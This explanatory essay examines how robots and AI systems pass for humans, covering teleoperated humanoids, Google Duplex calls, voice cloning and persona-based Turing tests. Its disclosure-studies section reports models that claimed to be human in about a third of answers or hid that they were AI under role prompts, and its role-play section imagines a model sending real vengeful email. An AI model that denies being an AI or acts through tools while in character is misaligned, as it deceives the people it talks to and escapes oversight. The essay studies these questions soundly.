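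The plan had supporters too. Beehler said that his students had to travel an hour or two to see new technology, and that no robot could replace a teacher. The area's state senator, George Borrello, liked the idea of tutoring for families who couldn't pay for it. Starkey and Moltow's *Why was a lifelike robot called 'Sally' going to teach* cites a 2026 analysis of 146 studies, which found that social robots improved learning, but only with a teacher present.

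That condition suits the robot in the chair better than the avatar, which every student with a laptop could have used at home at any hour. The avatar would have had more chance to act without anyone watching. NYSUT did ask about "late-night conversations", but the robot's body got most of the attention. If the district had bought only the avatar, it might have had much less trouble, even though many of the questions about privacy and wrong answers would have been the same.

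The union was right that no state rule had stopped the project. Its president, Melinda Person, credited press coverage, worried parents and teachers, and Rosa's letter, according to the Post-Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026). A bill followed on July 31. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to human-led instruction* (2026) would ban humanoid robots from teaching, supervising or counseling students. To count as humanoid, a robot must both physically resemble a human being and be able to interact with students at least semi-autonomously. Software without a body, including avatars, could still supplement lessons under a certified educator's direct supervision. But schools could not keep students' conversations after a session, so an avatar like Sally's would have no record of the previous day's conversations.

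The bill makes an exception for robots in robotics and AI courses, where Salamanca planned to start. Students in those courses could study how Sally worked, but the robot still could not answer instructional questions. That would rule out a use Beehler had suggested, in which a student asks Sally what an Arduino board is (a small circuit board used for teaching electronics).

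## Optimus and NEO: humanoid robots with a person at the controls

The New York bill applies only to robots that are at least semi-autonomous, so its ban might not cover a robot that a hidden person steered the whole time, although a child could not tell it from one that worked alone. In 2024 and 2025, Tesla and 1X, a robotics company in Palo Alto, California, publicly showed humanoid robots that served drinks and folded laundry while people controlled the robots' arms remotely. These operators chose the movements as they happened, whereas Sophia's staff wrote some of its words in advance.

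### How a person works a robot from another room

Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance. With a humanoid robot, it typically works like this:

1. Cameras in the robot's head send video to the operator's headset.
2. The headset and a controller in each hand track how the operator's head and hands move.
3. Software calculates which joint angles would put the robot's head and hands in matching positions, and motors move the joints.
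4. Other software keeps the robot balanced, because the operator can't feel it tipping.
5. A computer records the camera images together with the movements.

1X's operators use a Quest 3, a consumer headset, with two controllers, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. They work mostly by sight, probably with a delay. The site compares the experience to pouring red wine with numb hands. A robot can therefore fumble with a shirt even when a competent adult is steering it, and a viewer could easily mistake the hesitation for the robot working out what to do.

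The recording can be worth more to the company than the chore. Engineers use the recorded images and movements to train a model to predict what an operator would do next when given a new image. The robot then follows the model's predictions instead of an operator. Language models could be trained on text from the internet, but nobody had a comparable store of robot movements, so companies had to create one. Figure, another Californian robot maker, used about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings for its first Helix model, according to Alex Knowledge Base's *Helix*.

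Operators also finish jobs that the software can't. The head of Zeroth, another robot company, has said teleoperation in the home will be necessary for safety, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026).

A company can get a robot to fold a shirt on video in at least three ways, and they differ most when something unexpected happens:

| Method | Who chooses the movements | What happens if someone moves the shirt |
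|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator, at that moment | The operator sees it and reaches further |
| Programmed routine | The programmers, beforehand | The robot folds the air |
| Trained model | The model, from camera images | The robot adjusts, if its training prepared it for the change |

If nobody touches the shirt, all three can look the same.

### Optimus at Tesla's own events

Guests at Tesla's robotaxi event in October 2024 played rock, paper, scissors with the company's Optimus humanoid robots, took drinks from them and posed for photos with them. People were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla had not advertised, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*. At least one robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." Guests who didn't hear this may have thought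 the robots were acting on their own.

The Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla may have used operators because its chief executive, Elon Musk, asked for the robots at short notice. Short notice would not explain why Tesla left the operators out of its publicity.

In early December 2025, Tesla held an event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". A video on Reddit shows an Optimus handing out water bottles. It knocks some off a desk, raises both hands toward its head and falls backward. The gesture looked like someone pulling off a headset, so viewers guessed that an operator had done that and the robot had copied the movement.

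A teleoperated robot would move this way, and given what Tesla did in 2024, an operator seems the most likely explanation, but the clip doesn't prove it. Tesla has also trained Optimus with workers in motion-capture suits and headsets, and a model that learned from those recordings might reproduce a worker's gesture. Or the robot may have raised its arms because it was losing its balance. Tesla did not immediately answer Fortune's request for comment.

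Musk has denied teleoperation on other occasions. In October 2025 he wrote that an Optimus practicing martial arts in a video was "AI, not tele-operated". That month another Optimus took a fighting stance toward the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere, and Musk told investors that "nobody was controlling it". He made both statements about two months before the fall in Miami, so they aren't evidence of what happened there.

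Even if both are true, they rule out only an operator. Programmers could still have planned every kick, and a martial arts routine requires little understanding of the surroundings. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot software, said of robots in general in its announcement *π0.5* (2025) that getting one to do a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects is harder than making it agile.

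A year later, in October 2026, Musk himself made a similar point, arguing that many humanoid demonstrations only run scripted routines, and promised that a video would come within a month or two showing Optimus doing tasks that nobody had pre-programmed (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla also planned to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks in an "Optimus Academy", because it has no fleet of robots gathering data as its cars do.

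People can also make the opposite mistake and credit a person with what the machine does. Musk said that at the premiere "a lot of people walked past it thinking it was just a person". If they took Optimus for an actor in a costume, and it was working without an operator, they attributed too little agency to it. The only source for this is Musk, who was promoting the robot. The viewers of the Miami video would have made the same mistake if no operator was involved, though after 2024 they had reason to suspect one.

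### NEO and the "1X Expert"

1X launched NEO, a soft-bodied robot in a knitted suit, on October 28, 2025. It cost $20,000, or $499 a month, and the first deliveries were due in 2026. The announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. For chores it didn't know, owners could book a "1X Expert" to guide it.

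The same day, The Wall Street Journal released *I Tried the First Humanoid Home Robot. It Was Wild*, in which its technology columnist, Joanna Stern, tests NEO. The robot nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt. In the video, a voice says, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Merritt (2025) confirms in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO did none of the tasks in the test autonomously.

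Many more people saw 1X's own launch video, which had nearly 30 million views on X within days, according to Gizmodo. The reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labeled two scenes as autonomous, one in which NEO answers the door and one in which it puts away dishes. 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, replied that every action the video portrayed as AI was "100% autonomous". He added that 1X hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026 but had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work.

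1X labeled the autonomous scenes but not the others, so viewers could tell that a person was probably folding the laundry only if they noticed that the scene had no label and knew what that meant. Børnich's claim to have promised nothing is also hard to reconcile with his interview for Stern's test, in which he said that NEO would do "most of the things in your home autonomously" when it shipped, although the quality would vary at first.

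1X's wording makes the operator's role sound smaller than it was in Stern's test. On its product page, *NEO*, the company writes that the robot "works autonomously by default" and that an Expert can "remotely supervise its actions" during complex tasks. A supervisor watches someone else work, but Stern's operator was doing the work. The page also offers owners a feature called Remote Control, which lets them "pilot" NEO with their own headset, so 1X uses "pilot" for customers but "supervise" for its own staff. In 1X's defense, the page describes the robot it intends to sell, and Stern tried an early one.

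Some critics went further. On his blog Daring Fireball, John Gruber called the product "nothing but a scam" and "not autonomous at all" (*Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper*, 2025). "Scam" seems too strong, since the company let a reporter film its operator and advertised the Expert service from the start. If Børnich was right about the two labeled scenes, Gruber also understated the robot's autonomy.

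Customers have a practical reason to care who is in control, because a 1X employee may be looking into their home through the robot's cameras during an Expert session. Owners choose when a session takes place, can keep NEO out of certain rooms and may be able to have people blurred in the video. Børnich told Stern that anyone who bought the robot in 2026 had to accept this "social contract", because 1X needed data from homes to improve the robot.

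A visitor to the house has not agreed to this and may not know that there is an operator. NEO talks using a built-in language model, so it could chat on its own while an employee moved its hands. A guest who correctly recognized that a machine was talking might then conclude that nobody was watching. The lights around NEO's ears show its status, but they would help only a guest who knew what they meant.

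### What 1X had delivered by late 2026

In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced a "world model" meant to reduce its dependence on operators. The model generates a video of a requested task being carried out, and a second model turns that video into movements. 1X showed NEO packing a lunch box, ironing a shirt and operating a toilet seat, and said that its data contained no earlier examples of some of these tasks. It did not report how often NEO succeeded.

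Before the first deliveries, 1X had not said which functions would work without human help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. In October, TIME put the robot on its list of the year's best inventions. Ten days later, the Russian magazine Компьютерра described it in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) as on sale but controlled by an operator in a headset. On November 3, Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026), though Børnich had promised to get it into homes before the end of the year. A year after the launch, 1X had apparently not begun home deliveries, and outsiders had little basis for judging how much NEO could do alone.

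Koetsier wrote about a video from 1X's chief designer in which a defective NEO head sits on some books. Someone asks it to pick a movie, and it starts *The Lord of the Rings* on the television. A smart speaker can do much the same. Choosing a film and talking about it are easier for current AI than handling laundry, so a robot's conversation is a poor guide to what its hands can do without an operator.

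### Ten videos and their labels

Viewers mostly meet these robots in the makers' own videos. On October 28, 2026, Token Runner checked ten of them, from six makers, for any statement in the video or on the maker's page that the robot was working by itself:

| What the maker stated | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is autonomous | 3 | Figure |
| Parts of the video are autonomous | 1 | AGIBOT |
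| Nothing either way | 5 | Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked, because the video had no captions | 1 | 1X |

Token Runner concludes that none of the ten videos tells viewers when a person is steering, but it didn't check the one from 1X, so the conclusion applies only to the other nine. The sample is also too small to show much about the industry. If Figure's three videos were left out, only one of the remaining seven would have any confirmed label.

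A missing label doesn't mean that a person was in control, either. Unitree marked a September 2026 video "Fully Autonomous", then launched its H2-X robot in October with an unlabeled post that had 14.7 million impressions on X. An operator may have been steering the H2-X, or Unitree may not have thought to add the words. As long as makers label only some of their autonomous videos, viewers can't draw a conclusion from a missing label. A rule that every video must state who or what was in control would remove the doubt, provided the makers told the truth.

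### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure has offered more evidence than a label. In September 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), wrote on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent robots into them to work without any new training. He posted four hours of video. The robots ran a model called Helix 2.5 and were assigned to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels.

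The scoring was strict, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for example, and got no credit for putting away 12. If a person had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure. In a blind evaluation, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports.

Figure compared this with a version of the same model that had not first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people doing everyday things. That version succeeded 9% of the time. Neither version had an operator, so the gap between 9% and 56% measures the value of learning from people's recorded behavior, not the difference between autonomy and teleoperation.

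The robots had never been in these homes or handled these toys, towels and bedclothes, but they had trained on the three tasks in other places. People still helped a little. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a clip in which someone hands the robot a basket for the toys. When the robot fails to grasp the last item, it tries again from another angle without help. The toy task takes about a minute and a half, while the task with four towels takes more than five minutes.

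The rule about interventions matters because operators can hide the difference between a good robot and a bad one. Suppose a robot finishes a share *s* of its chores alone, and an operator rescues a share *r* of the rest. The customer then sees

*finished chores = s + r × (1 − s)*

If operators rescue nine out of ten failures, a robot that succeeds 56% of the time alone will appear to finish about 96% of its chores, and one that succeeds 9% of the time will appear to finish about 91%. Customers would find the two almost equally reliable, although the first needs an operator for 44 chores in every hundred and the second for 91. These figures assume that a rescue is equally likely to work for both robots, which may not be true. Still, the share of finished chores is a poor measure of what a robot can do alone unless the company also reports how often a person took over.

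Figure designed, ran and scored the test itself, and three chores are a small part of housework. Some competitors said the model doesn't generalize at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with 237 successes in unfamiliar homes, unless those homes were more like the training sites than Figure's description suggests. Figure also claimed less than its critics imply, writing that "the point is not that general humanoid robotics is solved."

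### Does a human shape promise too much?

Rodney Brooks has worked in robotics for almost five decades, and his companies have sold many robots. The first law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* is that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is". Customers will reject a robot that does less than its appearance led them to expect. His example is the Roomba, a flat disk that cleans floors. Nobody expects it to wash windows, because it doesn't look as though it could. By the same reasoning, people will expect a robot with two arms, two legs and ten fingers to do whatever a person can do around the house.

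Brooks also mentions the Packbot, a military robot that looks like a miniature tank. In 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, workers steered Packbots through the wrecked reactor buildings, where the robots opened doors, climbed stairs covered in rubble and filmed the pressure gauges. The Packbot depended on operators just as NEO did in Stern's test, but its shape led people to expect only that it could cross rough ground. This suggests that teleoperation is not deceptive in itself, but misleads people when a robot's shape or sales pitch makes them expect a machine that works alone.

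Makers reply that they have practical reasons for the human shape. People build homes for human bodies, so a similar body helps a robot squeeze past a bed and reach across it. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, explains the design of home robots' limbs this way. A newer argument is that a human shape helps with training. 1X said in its January announcement that NEO could learn from internet video of people because its body was so close to a human one, and Figure's results suggest that such learning can work.

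These are good reasons for giving a robot arms and hands, and a machine shaped like a Roomba couldn't fold towels. But a human shape still suggests human abilities, and a customer who sees five fingers won't know that the engineers chose them partly to make training easier. So a maker that has a greater need for the human shape also has to tell people more about what the robot can't yet do.

Disappointment also depends on what buyers want. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only the low thousands were actually working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. A robot bought to dance at a trade fair does what its buyer wanted if it dances, whether or not a person controls it, but someone who bought NEO to do the laundry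 would be harder to please.

Brooks argues in his third law that after a laboratory demonstration, a robot technology needs more than ten years of steady improvement before it works 99.9% of the time. That standard allows one failure in 1,000, while Figure's robots failed 44 times in 100. But his timetable comes from experience with earlier robots, and training on recordings of people may shorten it.

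Crowe (2025) argues in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* that 1X should sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely, with cleaners or care workers steering robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. The company would earn money and gather training data long before the robot could work on its own. Crowe adds that 1X would have to be upfront about when a person was in control.

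That condition makes the proposal fair because a household that knows it is hiring a remote cleaner can ask who the person is, what they can see and who pays for a broken vase. If the household thought it had bought an autonomous robot, it would have no reason to ask.

The claim that companies need teleoperation to reach autonomy is weaker than it was in 2025. Figure got most of its improvement from recordings of people doing their own tasks, and 1X now hopes NEO will collect much of its own data. If those methods keep improving, companies will need fewer operators to teach their robots. They may still need operators to step in when a robot drops a plate, and customers will know about those interventions only if the company reports them.

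## Google Duplex and voices that pass for human

Google Duplex, a service that telephones businesses on a customer's behalf, also had human operators behind it. On May 8, 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two Duplex calls at the company's developer conference. In one, the program asked a hair salon for an appointment at noon. The receptionist offered 1:15, so it asked for something "between 10 A.M. and, uh, 12 P.M." and got ten o'clock. In the other, it tried to reserve a table for four, and the hostess said the restaurant wasn't too busy and the party could just come. The program answered "Oooh, I gotcha", according to the World Economic Forum's *Google’s AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018).

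The program never mentioned that it was a machine, and Scientific American reported that the people who answered clearly didn't know.

### What Duplex could do

A customer told Google's assistant what to book, and Duplex made the call in the background. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, the company's announcement, explain the main steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the other person's words into text.
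2. A neural network trained on anonymized phone calls combines that text with the sound of the call, the conversation so far and the details of the booking, and produces a reply.
3. Speech synthesis reads the reply aloud.

Google planned to test Duplex on restaurant reservations, hair appointments and questions about holiday opening hours. It couldn't hold a general conversation. When it detected that a task was too hard, it signaled a human operator to finish the call.

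Within those limits, Duplex had far more actual agency than ELIZA. The customer set the goal, but the program chose the words and committed the customer to an appointment without anyone approving it first.

The hesitations had technical uses. An "um" could cover a join between two pieces of synthesized speech, or fill the time while the program was processing. People expect an instant answer to "hello?", so Duplex sometimes skipped its main network and used a rougher method that replied in under a tenth of a second. After a complicated sentence, a quick reply could sound unnatural, so the engineers sometimes added a delay.

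When Duplex said "um" to fill processing time, it correctly signaled that it needed a moment, but the added delays didn't reflect any such need. Either way, the listener would probably hear a person thinking, and a person who can book a table can also answer a question about the guests. In June 2018, when Google let reporters take Duplex's calls, Lauren Goode of Wired asked whether the diners had allergies or needed a high chair. Duplex passed the call to an operator, Fortune (2018) reported.

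### The objections, and a promise kept slowly

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying". She objected that Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line (Meyer, 2018, *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*). Other critics called the hesitations "deception by design", and Speech Technology's *Google’s Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* raised the possibility that Google had scripted or edited the recordings. In its announcement, Google described the recordings as conversations between a fully automatic system and real businesses.

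Tufekci was probably too harsh about Google's motive, since the hesitations had technical uses. But Google had also found in user studies that they made conversations sound more natural. A company that makes a voice sound natural and doesn't identify it as a machine can expect people to be misled, whatever its engineers intended.

Within days, Google said it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in". Its original announcement had promised only to be clear about "the intent of the call", which wouldn't require disclosing that the caller was a machine. Google didn't explain how the disclosure would work, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*.

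In an early real call that November, Duplex told a restaurant that it was calling from Google for a client and that the call might be recorded. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls*, noted that Duplex didn't mention that it was automated. By May 2019, Duplex was introducing itself as Google's automated booking service, at least in the one automated call that New York Times reporters witnessed.

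### The caller who really was a person

The same reporters also found a call that was labeled as coming from a machine but was made by a person. At Lao Thai Kitchen in Albany, California, the caller ID read "Google Assistant", and a man with an Irish accent asked for a table for two. When asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and said no. The waiter, Jimmy Tran, said afterward that the caller sounded "very real" and "perfectly human". Google confirmed that the caller was a human working in a call center, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019).

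Tran had reason to expect a machine, because the reporters had told the restaurants that they were testing Duplex. The caller's voice and his truthful answer correctly suggested that he was human, but they couldn't prove it, since a program could have produced the same laugh and denial.

Google told the newspaper that a person started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped into about 15% of the calls the machine started. So out of 100 calls, a person started 25 and joined about 11 more, and the machine handled the other 64 alone. The newspaper concluded that Duplex was "still largely operated by humans", which is a stronger claim than those figures support. People had made three of the reporters' four successful bookings, but two of those three were at the same restaurant, and Google said it may not have been sure that this restaurant took reservations.

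Google also used human callers when it suspected that a customer was a spammer. The newspaper thought the calls might also supply training data, as the work of 1X's headset operators does.

Duplex made the fourth booking by itself. Jin Park, the manager of a Korean restaurant, had it repeat the date and party size several times, then asked whether there would be any children. Duplex replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't too sure. Park was impressed. The reply would suit almost any question about the diners, and Duplex had also mentioned a "client" in the November call, so this may have been a stock answer. If so, the answer was true but hid a gap in the program's information, much as ELIZA's therapist script did.

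During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google reported in *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* that 99% of Duplex calls were entirely automated. By then Duplex was also phoning many businesses to check their opening hours, and Google gave no separate figure for bookings. Some of the rise from 64% may therefore reflect easier calls.

### GPT-4o and the language of attachment

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could talk aloud about almost anything. That August, OpenAI published a system card, a report on the model's safety testing. OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It suggested that such relationships might help lonely people but also reduce their need for human company.

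Like Weizenbaum's secretary, the testers knew they were talking to a program. The card didn't report how many of them spoke this way, or whether people typing to the same model did so less often. The observation is a reason to study attachment to voices, but it doesn't show that the voice caused any attachment.

### Can listeners tell?

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether people can recognize an artificial voice when they know that some of the voices are artificial. In October 2024 they ran three experiments, each with 50 native English speakers living in the UK. Every recording was a single sentence read aloud. The researchers used 40 real speakers, 40 clones of those speakers (each made from about four minutes of speech), and 40 generic AI voices that weren't copies of anyone. The clones and generic voices came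 from ElevenLabs, a commercial provider.

| What listeners heard | Real voices judged human | Clones judged human | Generic AI voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic voices | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real voices and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three kinds | 72% | 70% | 39% |

In the first experiment, which used generic voices, listeners were right 70% of the time. In the second, they correctly identified 62% of the real voices and 42% of the clones, or 52% overall, barely better than chance.

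Every experiment used the same real recordings, but listeners judged them human far less often when the other voices were clones. Good clones made people doubt real speakers, which is roughly what happened to the Irish caller.

Lavan and colleagues removed breaths from the recordings and used real speech without stutters or hesitations, so their results can't show how much an "um" helps a machine pass for human. A sentence about rainbows also gives a listener fewer clues than a conversation, in which a strange answer might reveal that the speaker is a program.

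They also looked for "hyperrealism", where people judge artificial voices human more often than real ones, and found none on average. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did find something like it in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*. Their 177 American listeners rated voice clones as more humanlike and warmer than the original speakers (2.8 against 2.4 for warmth on a five-point scale), and reported trusting the clones more.

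Accent may explain much of the difference. The 2026 study cloned the voices of 86 non-native English speakers, which made them sound more like native speakers, and its listeners spoke only English. Listeners in the British study also judged British accents more real than American ones. People may partly base their ratings of how human a voice sounds on how familiar it is.

### Asking the voice what it is

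People who can't tell by listening whether they're talking to a machine can ask, and *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how well that works. In its survey of 503 people in the UK, 63% had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the responses included a direct question. Others included indirect questions such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?", and 37% contained no attempt to find out.

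Next, the researchers played recordings of the direct questions to six speech models. Each model had instructions to play a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and the instructions didn't mention disclosure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified itself as AI least often, about 10% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-Audio did so most often, 57% of the time. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model. When the researchers added the instruction "Never say you are AI", disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%, even among the text and speech models that had done best.

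When models didn't disclose that they were AI, they more often claimed to be human than dodged the question. Across text and speech, models explicitly claimed to be human in 35% of answers and gave ambiguous answers in 20%.

If 31 people in 100 ask directly and the best speech model gives a straight answer 57% of the time, about 18 of the 100 will learn the truth that way. A few more will learn it from indirect questions. But everyone in the study was told to find out, whereas a caller who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

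*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same institute, found that even a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, cut disclosure from almost 100% to under 50% in most of the text models it tested. In that study, GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text, but all four models that *RealityTest* tested both ways disclosed less often in voice. *Disclosure by Design* used synthetic voices for its spoken questions, while *RealityTest* used recordings of people, who also worded their questions differently, so it isn't clear that speech itself makes disclosure less likely.

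Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model, so that a company using the model can't leave disclosure out. They acknowledge that this would not protect someone who never thinks to ask, such as a parent who hears a clone of their child's voice in a fake kidnapping call.

Both studies tested models rather than working phone services, and a service can identify itself in its first sentence regardless of what the model would say later. There is little evidence about what services do. Zeeg, a small vendor, announced in *AI agents now disclose themselves at call start* (2026) that its new phone agents come with an opening message telling callers they are speaking with an AI. Customers can edit the message, so it is only a default, although laws in the EU and California now require disclosure in some cases.

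### The case for a natural voice

A natural voice lets people talk as they normally do, without learning a machine's commands. Leviathan and Matias point out that a small business with no online booking system could accept Duplex's reservations without training anyone or buying anything. Customers save the time of a phone call, and those who have trouble hearing or don't speak the local language can book a table without someone else's help. Even the "umm" can give the listener a little time to prepare for what comes next, according to Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex’s Chatter Is Not Quite Human*.

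Artificial voices can also be easier to understand. PsyPost describes research in which voice clones were more intelligible than real people against background noise, which is promising for people who speak through a device. Cloning preserves unusual voices less well. It copies hoarse or strained speech poorly, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices*, and it weakened the accents of Zhou's speakers. Someone who has lost the ability to speak might get a clear, pleasant voice that their family doesn't quite recognize.

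Few of these benefits require fooling anyone. Duplex introduced itself as automated when it called Park, and he still described the call as "perfect". Some designers would go further and make machines sound robotic, but unlike an announcement, that could make calls less clear and comfortable.

Announcing that a caller is a machine also has a drawback. A restaurant that gets a lot of automated sales calls might hang up on any caller that identifies itself as a machine, and a deaf customer using the service would then not get a table. Google's experience suggests that such a service can still work. Duplex had completed more than a million bookings by the time Google wrote that it always disclosed that it was automated, although some of those bookings were made before it identified itself clearly.

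## Persona experiments: the Turing test and a month with a chatbot called Day

Duplex passed for a person on the phone, but it could talk about little except bookings. Current language models can pass for people in typed conversation on almost any subject. How often they succeed depends heavily on the character they are told to play.

### How a persona is made

A developer first trains a language model to predict text written by a huge number of people. The model can then continue a love letter, a lecture or an insult in the style of whoever seems to be writing. The developer trains it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, until it normally replies as one character, its default persona. This persona is a helpful assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

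A company that builds a product on the model can add another persona by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every message and that users don't normally see. Suppose the prompt reads, "You are Marta, 58, a retired nurse. You are dry and you hate fuss." The model will write like Marta and may describe night shifts that never happened. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) lists writing style, language and the handling of long-term memory among the things a role prompt can influence.

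Marta can do exactly what the model could do before. If the model couldn't issue refunds, adding "You are in charge of refunds" to the prompt won't change that, though a customer may well get a reply saying that the money is on its way. The ability to issue refunds comes from other software that the company connects to the model.

### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes chatbots in terms of a simulator and its simulacra. The simulator is the model plus the procedure that draws its output piece by piece and the interface that displays it. The simulacra are the characters it can produce, such as Marta. On this account, a chatbot acts but doesn't act "for itself", and it is a mistake to say that it has beliefs or goals. A character can still appear to have them if the model plays it convincingly.

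This explains how the same model can be shy in one chat window and bossy in another. It also suggests that the threats and abuse some users have coaxed out of chatbots come from a role, just as the polite assistant's replies do, and don't reveal the model's true self.

The most serious objection is that role play can have real consequences. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can affect the world, through its user or through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". A model that plays a vengeful employee and has access to the company's email sends a real message, and learning that the model was playing a role does not help the person who receives it.

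The objection holds for anyone who has to supervise such a system. What the model sent, whether anyone approved it and how long it carried on are the same whether or not it was in character. The role-play account is more useful for predicting what the model will do next. A chatbot's stated aims may not outlast the conversation, since a different prompt can produce a character with different aims.

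Other critics think the account denies too much. Freire and colleagues describe the philosopher Attah's argument that language models have communicative intentions in a weak sense, because they select from many things they could say. They reply that a wide choice of outputs may not be enough if the model has no goals of its own.

### GPT-4.5 with and without a character

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, then decides which is the person. In earlier tests with older language models, judges spotted the machine more than 90% of the time.

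For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge had five minutes and saw both conversations on a split screen. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

The prompt for every language model included the sentence "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It also supplied recent news and facts that participants would know. In some games the prompt added a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human:

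| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73% of the time, double its rate without one. Judges must have noticed some difference between the machine and the person and mistaken it for a sign that the machine was human, because guessing would have led them to pick the machine only half the time.

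Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in a pilot study with five prompts and seven models, so 73% isn't typical of what a persona does. The figures without the persona don't show how a model behaves in everyday use either, since those models were also prompted to pass as human. GPT-4o came last, but it was tested only without the persona. In an earlier test that Jones and Bergen cite, where judges talked to one partner at a time, GPT-4o with a persona passed as human 77% of the time.

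The experiment included ELIZA as a check on the judges. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), which describes an earlier experiment, explains that a system might score well because it imitates people expertly or because the judges are gullible. A program as simple as ELIZA should fail if the judges are competent. It did fail, although judges still judged it, rather than the real person, to be human in almost a quarter of games. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

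The judges' reasons may help explain this. Judges most often mentioned style (27% of reasons), such as typos, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many just had a feeling. One of the more accurate reasons was that a witness didn't know something "that any AI should know". ELIZA contains no general knowledge, so judges who took ignorance as a sign of a human could have mistaken it for a person.

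Judges spent most of their time on things a language model does easily. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in about half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective methods, perhaps because the models had learned from so much writing about both. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

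People also supplied much of what made the models convincing. In the 2024 experiment, researchers gave the model a persona that used slang, wrote very short messages, made occasional spelling mistakes and was uninterested in the game. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

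GPT-4.5 had hardly more actual agency in this game than ELIZA did. With or without the persona, the judge always wrote first, the model could only type a reply, and the conversation ended after five minutes.

### Longer games and another language

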